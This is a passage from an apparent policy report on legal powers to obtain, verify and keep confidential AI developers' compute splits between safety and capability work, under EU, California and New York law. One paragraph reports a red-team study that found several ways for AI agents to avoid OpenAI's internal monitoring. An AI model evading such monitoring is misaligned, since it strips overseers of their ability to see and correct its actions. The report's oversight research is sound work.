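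The European Commission's power to impose periodic penalty payments under the AI Act is doubtful. Article 101 mentions them when it lists what the Commission must consider in setting an amount, and the Commission's implementing regulation refers to them in its rules on time limits. Neither text specifies when the Commission may impose such a payment or how large it may be. A rich developer might therefore decide to pay one fine and keep its records secret, though the Commission could send a new request and fine it again.

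Delay alone wouldn't help the developer much. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and that period restarts whenever it sends a request, asks for access or invites the developer to a structured dialogue, up to a limit of ten years. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer preliminary findings and allow a reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act penalises a refusal to answer a state subpoena. If a company doesn't answer one, the attorney general asks a court to order compliance, and disobeying that order is contempt. In California, a judge can jail a person who is able to comply until they do. Under New York's Martin Act, ignoring a subpoena without reasonable cause is itself a crime.

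Letitia James used this procedure in 2022, when a New York judge held Donald Trump in contempt for failing to produce documents she had subpoenaed in her investigation of his company's finances. The judge fined him $10,000 a day until the total reached $110,000. Anthropic earns $10,000 in about five seconds, so a judge would need to set a much larger daily fine to put pressure on a frontier developer. But paying doesn't end a company's duty to comply, and its executives would be personally at risk.

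New York's new AI office, DIGIT, can impose one penalty without suing. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lets it charge a developer $1,000, after notice and a hearing, for each day the developer fails to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it. A full year would cost $365,000, which Anthropic takes in as revenue in about three minutes. The same section gives large developers a much stronger reason to file, because it forbids them to operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. If DIGIT adopted a valid rule requiring compute figures in the statement, that prohibition would apply to developers that left them out.

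### Challenging a request in the EU

A developer can ask the General Court to annul an Article 91 request, normally within about two months of receiving it. The court will hear the case only if the request is legally binding. If the Commission argues that a simple request is too informal to challenge, it can hardly then fine a developer for ignoring it.

Suing doesn't suspend the duty to answer. The developer has to ask separately for a suspension and show that answering would cause serious harm that a later judgment couldn't repair. Facebook obtained a partial suspension in October 2020. It covered documents containing sensitive personal data, until the parties could arrange a secure way for officials to view them. Chip-hours aren't personal data, so a developer would have to argue instead that the Commission's safeguards for business secrets were inadequate.

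Without a suspension, the developer would have to hand over the figures long before it won. The cement makers in *HeidelbergCement* waited five years for the court to annul the Commission's demand. A developer could instead refuse, wait for a fine and challenge the fine, but this is riskier. The Court of Justice can increase a fine as well as reduce or cancel it, and a company that missed the deadline for challenging the request might no longer be able to argue that the request was unlawful.

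#### Lawyers' advice and self-incrimination

The AI Act's provisions on requests and fines don't mention legal privilege, the rule that keeps a lawyer's advice confidential. A court would probably apply the privilege rules from competition law, which protect advice from an independent lawyer qualified in the European Economic Area if it relates to the company's defence. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the Court of Justice refused to protect emails between a manager and the company's in-house lawyer.

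Legal privilege wouldn't protect scheduler logs anywhere, because they aren't legal advice. It could protect some messages about which safety share to publish. If an in-house lawyer in San Francisco had advised managers on which definition to use, US law would normally protect that advice, but EU competition rules would not.

EU law also gives companies a limited right not to incriminate themselves, which comes from *Orkem* (1989). The Commission had ordered Orkem, a French chemical company, to answer questions about a suspected plastics cartel. The Court of Justice held that a company must supply facts and existing documents even if they help to prove its guilt, but that the Commission can't force it to admit an infringement. The Court upheld questions about who had attended meetings and struck down some that would have made Orkem admit to agreements on prices and quotas.

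Most questions about compute are on the permitted side of that line. The AI Office could ask how many chip-hours the evaluation team requested and how many it received, because these are questions of fact. The developer could refuse to answer "Why did you give the team inadequate compute?", because that question calls for an admission that the compute was inadequate. The AI Office would lose little by dropping it, since officials could use the chip-hour figures to judge whether the team had enough.

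### Challenging a subpoena in the United States

American companies have no right against self-incrimination, although their employees do. A developer would usually object on other grounds, by asking a state court to quash (cancel) or narrow the subpoena. In New York, it must first ask the attorney general to withdraw or modify the subpoena. In California, it can also wait until the attorney general seeks a court order and object then.

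State judges apply the relevance tests of *Brovelli* and *Anheuser-Busch*, which favour the attorney general. A developer could realistically hope to narrow a demand from two years of logs to six months of totals.

A recent Supreme Court decision has made it easier to take some objections to federal court instead. In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, New Jersey's attorney general was investigating possibly misleading information about abortion. He subpoenaed a religious nonprofit that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion, demanding its donors' names, phone numbers, addresses and employers. The nonprofit sued, arguing that the demand would deter donors and so violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech and association. Lower courts dismissed the case because no state court had yet ordered the nonprofit to comply.

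On 29 April 2026 all nine justices disagreed. In the court's view, such a demand does harm as soon as an official makes it and for as long as it remains outstanding (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The attorney general's later promise not to publish the donors' names didn't cure that harm.

The U.S. Supreme Court decided only that the nonprofit could sue, not whether the subpoena was lawful, according to King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women’s Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026). The judgment, *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), sent the case back to the appeals court. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight* (2026) described a broader ruling, reporting that the justices had found a likely First Amendment violation.

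Before this decision, a technology company could have trouble challenging a subpoena that the state hadn't yet tried to enforce. In 2016 a federal appeals court rejected Google's challenge to a Mississippi subpoena as premature for that reason. A developer can now sue earlier if it has a plausible free-speech claim, but that may be hard to show for a table of chip-hours, which doesn't identify donors or members.

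The developer might argue that the subpoena chills its own speech. If a company voluntarily publishes the share of its computing power that goes to safety, and the attorney general responds by demanding every draft and message about the figure, other developers might well decide to publish nothing. The attorney general would answer that the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims, and that investigators can't tell whether a claim is misleading without seeing how the company produced it. That answer justifies a demand for the calculation better than a demand for records of two years of internal debate about AI policy.

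A developer could also claim that a demand was retaliatory. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the Texas attorney general's demand for records from Media Matters, a media watchdog, because he had probably sent it in retaliation for the group's reporting on X. If an attorney general subpoenaed only the developers that had lobbied against a state AI bill, they could make a similar argument. But in 2018 a federal judge dismissed a case in which ExxonMobil accused the New York and Massachusetts attorneys general of investigating it because of its views on climate change.

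### Could federal law remove the state powers?

The federal government has tried to displace state AI laws since late 2025, but it had not removed SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. According to The Next Web (2026), the order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones and made some federal broadband money depend on states' restraint in regulating AI. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported that only the Justice Department met the order's March deadline.

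An executive order can't override a state statute on its own, as the law firm Manatt explains in *The Coming AI Preemption War*. The administration has to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. Manatt reports that the task force was considering a First Amendment challenge to SB 53. A court might see a duty to publish a safety framework as compelled speech. That argument is weaker against a confidential subpoena for existing records, because the company wouldn't have to express a view to anyone.

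Litigation can still stop a state's investigators, as it did in Colorado. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the state's law on AI and discrimination, and in April 2026 a federal magistrate judge temporarily froze investigations and enforcement under that law. A similar order against SB 53 would stop California's attorney general from investigating a developer for breaking its framework, though not necessarily from using older laws.

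Congress could displace state law directly. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Democrats then won both houses in the November elections. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mix of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard could follow. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to displace state law since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

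The effect on compute records would depend on how Congress worded the law. If it overrode only state laws written for AI, the attorneys general would lose the frameworks as a basis for subpoenas, and New York would lose DIGIT's rulemaking power. The attorneys general could still use their consumer, charity and securities laws to investigate a false figure for the share of compute spent on safety.

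SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A developer that does secret work for the Pentagon might use this clause to withhold the compute figures for that work, but the clause would be a poor excuse for withholding its other figures.

### Checking the numbers

If the developer answers with wrong figures, the EU's 3% maximum fine also applies, even if the developer was only negligent. A company remains fully responsible even if its lawyers supply the answer. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of wrong information.

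Competition law has a close precedent. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it had no reliable way to match users' accounts on the two services automatically. The Commission later found that Facebook's staff had known this was possible, and in 2017 it fined the company €110 million. A developer would take the same risk if it told the AI Office that its systems couldn't separate safety from capability work while its executives received a weekly report that separated the two.

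Officials first have to discover that a figure is wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that companies' own figures may be hard to verify, and that a company might understate how far it has automated research because it fears government intervention. Five kinds of evidence would help, though each has gaps.

| Evidence | What it can confirm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler logs | Which account ran each job, on how many chips and for how long | Clusters outside the log; the real purpose of a job |
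| Cloud bills | Total rented capacity, from an outside company | Chips the developer owns; how it used those it rented |
| Chip counts | The most compute the developer could have used | Idle time, undisclosed sites and every question of purpose |
| Audited accounts | Spending on broad categories such as research | Safety work within research; chip-hours |
| Staff testimony | Why a project existed and who chose its label | Work the witness didn't see; what a witness is afraid to mention |

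Together, these records are a good way to find missing compute. Suppose a developer has 100,000 identical chips, which can supply 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the developer reports 60 million chip-hours of work and 5 million of idle time, 7 million are unexplained. The chips may have been under repair, or the developer may have left a cluster out of its report. Cloud bills and maintenance records should show which.

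Accounts are a useful check on the reported split of computing power between customers and research, because outside auditors examine them and investors rely on them. But spending doesn't match chip-hours exactly. A company may spread the cost of a chip it owns over several years, and it may pay for reserved cloud capacity it never uses. A difference of a few percentage points between the accounts and the reported split wouldn't prove that anyone had lied.

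#### When capability work becomes "safety"

A developer could make itself look safer by relabelling projects, without hiding any chips. The imaginary company that uses 1,000 units of compute a month reports 250 for capability experiments and 15 for alignment research. Suppose 40 of the 250 go to training agents to follow long instructions more reliably. If managers rename that project "alignment", alignment research rises from 15 units to 55, and its share of all compute from 1.5% to 5.5%.

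The chip count, cloud bills and accounts would still match the report. The scheduler log might match too, if staff had changed the tag before running the jobs. The managers might even believe the new label, since an agent that follows instructions is safer in some ways as well as easier to sell.

An investigator would therefore need evidence about the work itself. Four requests would help:

- the history of each large project's labels, especially changes after the regulator's first letter
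- the proposal that persuaded managers to give the project its compute
- a list of commercial models that later used its code, data or results
- the underlying files for a random sample of "safety" jobs

A safety label would be hard to reconcile with a proposal to achieve "a 12% gain on coding tasks". A small sample could be enough to find such a case. If a tenth of the compute labelled safety went to something else, and officials picked 30 safety-labelled jobs at random, with each job's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used, they would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled job, though they would still need someone able to recognise it.

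This may be easier when AI agents do the research. People often start experiments without writing down why, whereas an agent usually has written instructions and leaves a record of its steps. Chan and colleagues note that such logs can make AI systems' work easier to audit than the same work by people. There would be so many logs that officials would probably need another AI model to sort them, and they would have to check that model's labels too.

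Whether relabelling is unlawful depends partly on how the regulator words its request. If the AI Office asks for "safety compute" without defining it, a developer can defend almost any reasonable definition. If the request defines capability research to include work expected to improve a commercial model's general abilities, a developer that reports such work as safety compute has given a wrong figure. California's ban on false statements is less strict because it has a good-faith exemption.

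### Staff who report a false figure

An employee may be the only person who can tell a regulator that a label changed for the wrong reason. In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act. EU whistleblower law prohibits retaliation against workers, contractors and former staff who report such breaches. That protection works through the national laws of member states, so an engineer in Dublin can rely on it much more easily than one in San Francisco.

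SB 53 has its own protection, but only for a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This would normally include the head of an evaluation team whose managers had refused its request for chips. It probably wouldn't include the engineer who runs the scheduler or the accountant who prepares the monthly compute report, though they are more likely to know the whole split. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, legislators also removed contractors from the protected group.

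Those employees can still rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which SB 53 expressly preserves. It protects any employee who reports to a government agency what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. An accountant who reports that "only 1.5% of our compute goes to alignment" hasn't described a breach, because no law sets a minimum. The accountant would have a much stronger claim to protection if they reported that the company had published 10% when managers knew the figure was misleading.

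SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, update them every month on any investigation and share their reports with directors and officers at least quarterly. If a covered employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

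### Who would do the checking?

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They have to test models as well as read companies' replies to requests, and more than 30 companies received requests in August. A unit of that size could examine one developer's compute closely for a few weeks, but couldn't check every frontier developer's logs each month.

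The EU's experience with online platforms suggests that enforcement will also be slow. Christoph points out that the Commission had a larger team to enforce the Digital Services Act and opened cases within months of gaining its powers, but imposed no fines in the first year. It opened its case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later.

Outside evaluators could do some of the work, and developers gave them unusually deep access in 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire,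 each with a defined scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

These arrangements weaken the objection that no outsider could safely or usefully look inside. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that, when the testing began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its runs of reinforcement learning, a type of training. If two people could find this out in three weeks, a similar team could probably trace a sample of safety jobs from the scheduler to the project files.

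But the evaluators' access depends on the developers' consent, and none of these agreements is known to include an audit of the compute split. A regulator could ask a developer to add one to its agreement. The evaluator would check the labels and totals against the logs, and the regulator would receive the checked table and a list of anything the evaluator couldn't verify. A developer might prefer this arrangement to handing over its logs, and a small public team would have much less work to do. Officials should still choose the sample of jobs themselves, because a developer could leave out the renamed ones.

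## Would anyone outside the regulator see the data?

People outside the regulator usually wouldn't see the data. In the EU, California and New York, officials who obtained a developer's compute split would have to keep most of it confidential, and they would probably refuse a journalist or researcher who asked for it. The figures are most likely to become public if a state attorney general uses them in a lawsuit, or if DIGIT, New York's new AI office, makes developers publish them.

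### What the AI Office must keep secret

The AI Act requires the Commission, and anyone else who helps apply the Act, to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*. The Act makes an exception where EU trade-secret law already allows disclosure, for example to expose wrongdoing. A table of chip-hours by purpose would almost certainly count as confidential. The EU treaties also bind Commission staff to professional secrecy, even after they leave, and this duty expressly covers information about companies' costs.

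*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how the Act sends sensitive information to narrower audiences. Authorities can see a model's technical file, for example, while the public gets a summary of the training content. The compute split would stay with the authorities, who must delete data they no longer need (springlex, *Article 78 Confidentiality*). The AI Office would therefore need a reason to keep old tables for comparison.

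A rival's lawyers could see more of a developer's figures than the public could. Suppose the AI Office accuses one developer of testing too little and cites another developer's evaluation compute as evidence. The accused company needs that evidence to defend itself, and the European Commission's implementing regulation lets it ask for the file once it has received the preliminary findings. The company itself gets the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets redacted. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom it has named in advance can see the unredacted file, and they may not pass on what they read. If one of them takes a job with the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, the Commission must be told. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from these advisers.

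Developers may be tempted to mark everything as secret, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that trade-secrecy claims would make the Act harder to enforce. Once the Commission opens formal proceedings, it can require a company to justify each redaction. It can also disclose information that isn't really secret, or that is secret but subject to "an overriding interest in its disclosure". The company has a week to object.

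### Could a journalist request the Commission's copy?

Any EU citizen or resident can ask for documents the European Commission holds. But its *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3080* (2024) presumes that releasing documents from certain procedures, such as competition cases, Digital Services Act cases and "comparable administrative procedures", would do harm, unless the applicant shows an overriding public interest. The list doesn't name the AI Act, but the Commission would surely call its AI investigations comparable. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* points out that no Court of Justice ruling had established such a presumption for the EU's new digital laws.

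A dispute about X shows how firmly the Commission defends this secrecy. In September 2023 a journalist asked for X's first report on the risks of its service. The Commission refused without assessing which parts were sensitive. According to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*, it argued that disclosure would damage the trust it relies on in dealing with platforms. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, replied that the law requires platforms to cooperate. Her *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) confirmed her finding of maladministration, but the Commission still released nothing, and she had no power to force it to.

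A request for compute records would be weaker than the journalist's. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish their risk reports eventually, whereas the AI Act doesn't require anyone to publish a compute split. A closer precedent is the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the refusal by the European Commission to give public access*, from December 2025, about documents from two open investigations connected with Romania's presidential election. Her staff read the documents, and she accepted the refusal. The Commission had relied on four conditions from EU case law:

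- the documents belong to one file
- special rules govern access to that file
- the procedure needs protection
- companies had to hand over possibly sensitive information

An AI Act investigation would seem to meet all four.

The data might not be much easier to get after the investigation ends. The Commission treats proceedings as ongoing until nobody can challenge the outcome in court, which can take years, and its presumption for "comparable" procedures isn't limited to ongoing ones. Comte (2026), in *ByteDance’s lawyer sees request for DMA documents rejected by EU judges*, reported that in February 2026 the EU's General Court refused a lawyer for ByteDance, then TikTok's owner, documents about the company's designation under the Digital Markets Act because of a related court case. The presumption can be rebutted, though, as the General Court's *Case T‑225/24* (2025) confirms for state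 aid. An applicant in 2032 would have a better chance of getting the split for 2026, because by then it would reveal little about the developer's plans.

The Commission also refuses requests that would require it to create a new document, so a journalist couldn't make officials calculate a developer's safety share if nobody had already done so. Whatever the Commission releases to one applicant becomes available to everyone, so it couldn't use this procedure to give the figures to university researchers but not to rival developers.

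### Public records in California and New York

SB 53 exempts incident reports, reports on internal use and reports from protected employees from California's Public Records Act. The California Legislature reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Within the emergency office, only staff with "a specific need to know" may see the reports on internal use. If a developer included its monitoring compute in one of those reports, the figure would be well protected. The exemption might not cover an email answering an official's follow-up question, so a careful developer would put the figure in the report.

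From 2027 the emergency office must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about critical safety incidents. The report doesn't have to cover internal use, so compute would appear only if it mattered to an incident. The attorney general will publish similar information about employees' reports. Neither report may compromise a developer's trade secrets.

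New York has similar exemptions, but one appears to contain a drafting error. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) exempts assessments of internal use submitted under section 1421, but developers submit their summaries under section 1422. A court would probably overlook the mistake, and New York's public-records law separately protects trade secrets. The Act doesn't exempt the disclosure statement, so if DIGIT added compute to that form, a developer would have to rely on the general protection for trade secrets.

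DIGIT's annual reports, which begin in 2028, can cover more than California's. They must include anonymised information about incidents and "any information that the office deems relevant to frontier model safety". DIGIT could rely on that phrase to publish industry-wide compute totals, as long as the totals didn't compromise trade secrets. It could also try to use its rulemaking authority to make developers publish how they split their compute. Such a rule would be harder to defend than one requiring confidential reports, because developers could object to the loss of secrecy as well as to DIGIT's authority.

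### When subpoenaed records become public

California makes it a crime for an official to reveal confidential business information from subpoenaed records, except in court or to certain other authorities. New York's Martin Act has a similar rule but lets the attorney general authorise disclosure. If an investigation ends without a lawsuit or settlement, the public may never learn what the records contained.

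If the attorney general sues, the complaint can quote the data. The developer may ask the judge to seal the sensitive parts, but courts in both states presume that their files are public. A judge might well seal next year's training budget, but sealing the figure at the centre of the case would be much harder to justify. If the state alleged that a company had advertised a 10% safety share while its managers privately used a figure of 1.5%, the public couldn't follow the case without knowing the 1.5% figure.

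California and New York were among 33 states that jointly sued Meta in October 2023 over its effects on young users. The first public version of the complaint was heavily redacted, but a much fuller version released about a month later quoted internal messages.

A court dispute over a subpoena can also make information public. In March 2017, while investigating ExxonMobil, New York's attorney general told a judge that the company's former chief executive, Rex Tillerson, had used the email alias "Wayne Tracker" to discuss climate change. The state didn't sue the company until 19 months later.

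A settlement may reveal less than a trial, because the parties negotiate its contents. But an attorney general could ask the developer to publish its safety share every year under an agreed definition. That would be more useful to outsiders than a single old figure in a complaint.

### Can the authorities share what they learn?

New York's office has the most freedom to share developers' reports, and the AI Office faces the clearest restrictions on sending information abroad.

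| Who holds what | Who else may receive it |
|---|---|
| AI Office: replies to requests | Scientific panel, appointed experts and EU authorities that need it; foreign regulators under confidentiality arrangements |
| California emergency office: incident reports | Legislature, governor, federal government and "appropriate state agencies" |
| California emergency office: summaries of internal use | SB 53 names nobody |
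| California attorney general: subpoenaed records | Prosecutors and agencies, including in other states, responsible for the unlawful activity found |
| DIGIT: incident reports and summaries of internal use | Other governmental entities, at its discretion |

The scientific panel could receive compute figures, since the Commission can request information on its behalf. Panel members must keep the figures confidential, and so must experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model. The Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to protect business secrets.

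The last paragraph of *Article 78* lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. By early December 2026, no such arrangement with California or New York was publicly known. Getting the developer's consent would be simpler. Companies in international merger cases often sign waivers that let European and American officials discuss their files, and an AI developer might sign one to avoid preparing three tables with three sets of definitions.

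DIGIT can send a summary to California or Brussels without an arrangement of this kind, but the RAISE Act exempts the summary only from New York's public-records law. California's exemption covers reports that developers submit under SB 53, so its emergency office might need another legal reason to withhold a copy that came from New York. DIGIT should settle that question before sending a summary.

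### How much secrecy is justified?

Some of this information deserves strong protection. Rivals who saw a plan to reserve half a developer's chips for a training run in March would know roughly when to expect its next model. Records showing that a misuse filter screens only a fifth of conversations would help people evade it, and a list of clusters could help someone trying to steal a model. Chan and colleagues, who favour confidential reporting to governments, note that many frontier developers stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024.

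The risk is much smaller for a rounded percentage from six months ago. Anthropic published its safety share for one week in July 2026 about two months later, and there is no public sign that this helped a competitor. The Commission's argument about trust has some merit, because developers volunteer information that officials might not know to request, but it doesn't justify treating every figure as equally risky to disclose.

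If the data stay secret, outsiders also can't check what developers say about safety, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge of compute for alignment. A regulator might have the figures but too few staff to examine them, or might decide that a misleading claim wasn't worth a lawsuit. Researchers could catch some misleading claims themselves if they had even a rough annual breakdown. Past compute shares with fixed definitions are therefore the best candidates for publication, while plans, logs and details of safeguards should stay confidential.

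### Would an industry-wide total protect developers?

A regulator could publish one safety share for the whole industry. Suppose three developers use the same amount of compute. One of them, A, is the imaginary company from earlier examples, which counts alignment research, evaluations and misuse filters as safety work.

| Developer | All compute | Safety compute | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
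| A | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| B | 1,000 | 15 | 1.5% |
| C | 1,000 | 35 | 3.5% |
| Combined | 3,000 | 90 | 3% |

The regulator publishes only the 3%. A knows it contributed 40 of the 90 units, so B and C must have used the other 50, an average of 2.5%. A also knows that neither can be above 5%, because the other would then have a negative share. If C publishes its own 3.5%, A can subtract another 35 units and work out that B's share is 1.5%.

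Hiding the total amount of compute would hardly protect A's rivals. Even if A knew only that their combined compute was between 1,800 and 2,200 units, it could still put their average share between 2.4% and 2.5%. Rounding the combined share to the nearest whole percent would protect them better. A would then know only that the combined share was between 2.5% and 3.5%, so its rivals' average could be anywhere from 1.75% to 3.25%.

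Regular publication reveals more. If the combined share fell to 2% the next month while A's stayed the same, A would know its rivals' average had dropped from 2.5% to 1%. A might then decide it could cut its own safety work too.

US competition authorities faced a similar problem when health-care companies wanted to share prices or costs through surveys. Their guideline required each statistic to combine data from at least five companies, with none accounting for more than 25% of it, and the data had to be more than three months old. The authorities withdrew the guideline in 2023, but it is still a sensible starting point. The three developers in the example would fail the first two conditions. A real total might also fail, because a few companies own most of the frontier compute.

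Industry totals would help track whether safety research is keeping up overall, but not check a particular company's claim. For that, a regulator could compare the claim with the company's records and publish only whether they match. If C had announced a 3.5% safety share, officials could confirm the figure, along with its definition and the period it covers, without revealing anything else about C's compute. B would still escape scrutiny because it had announced nothing.
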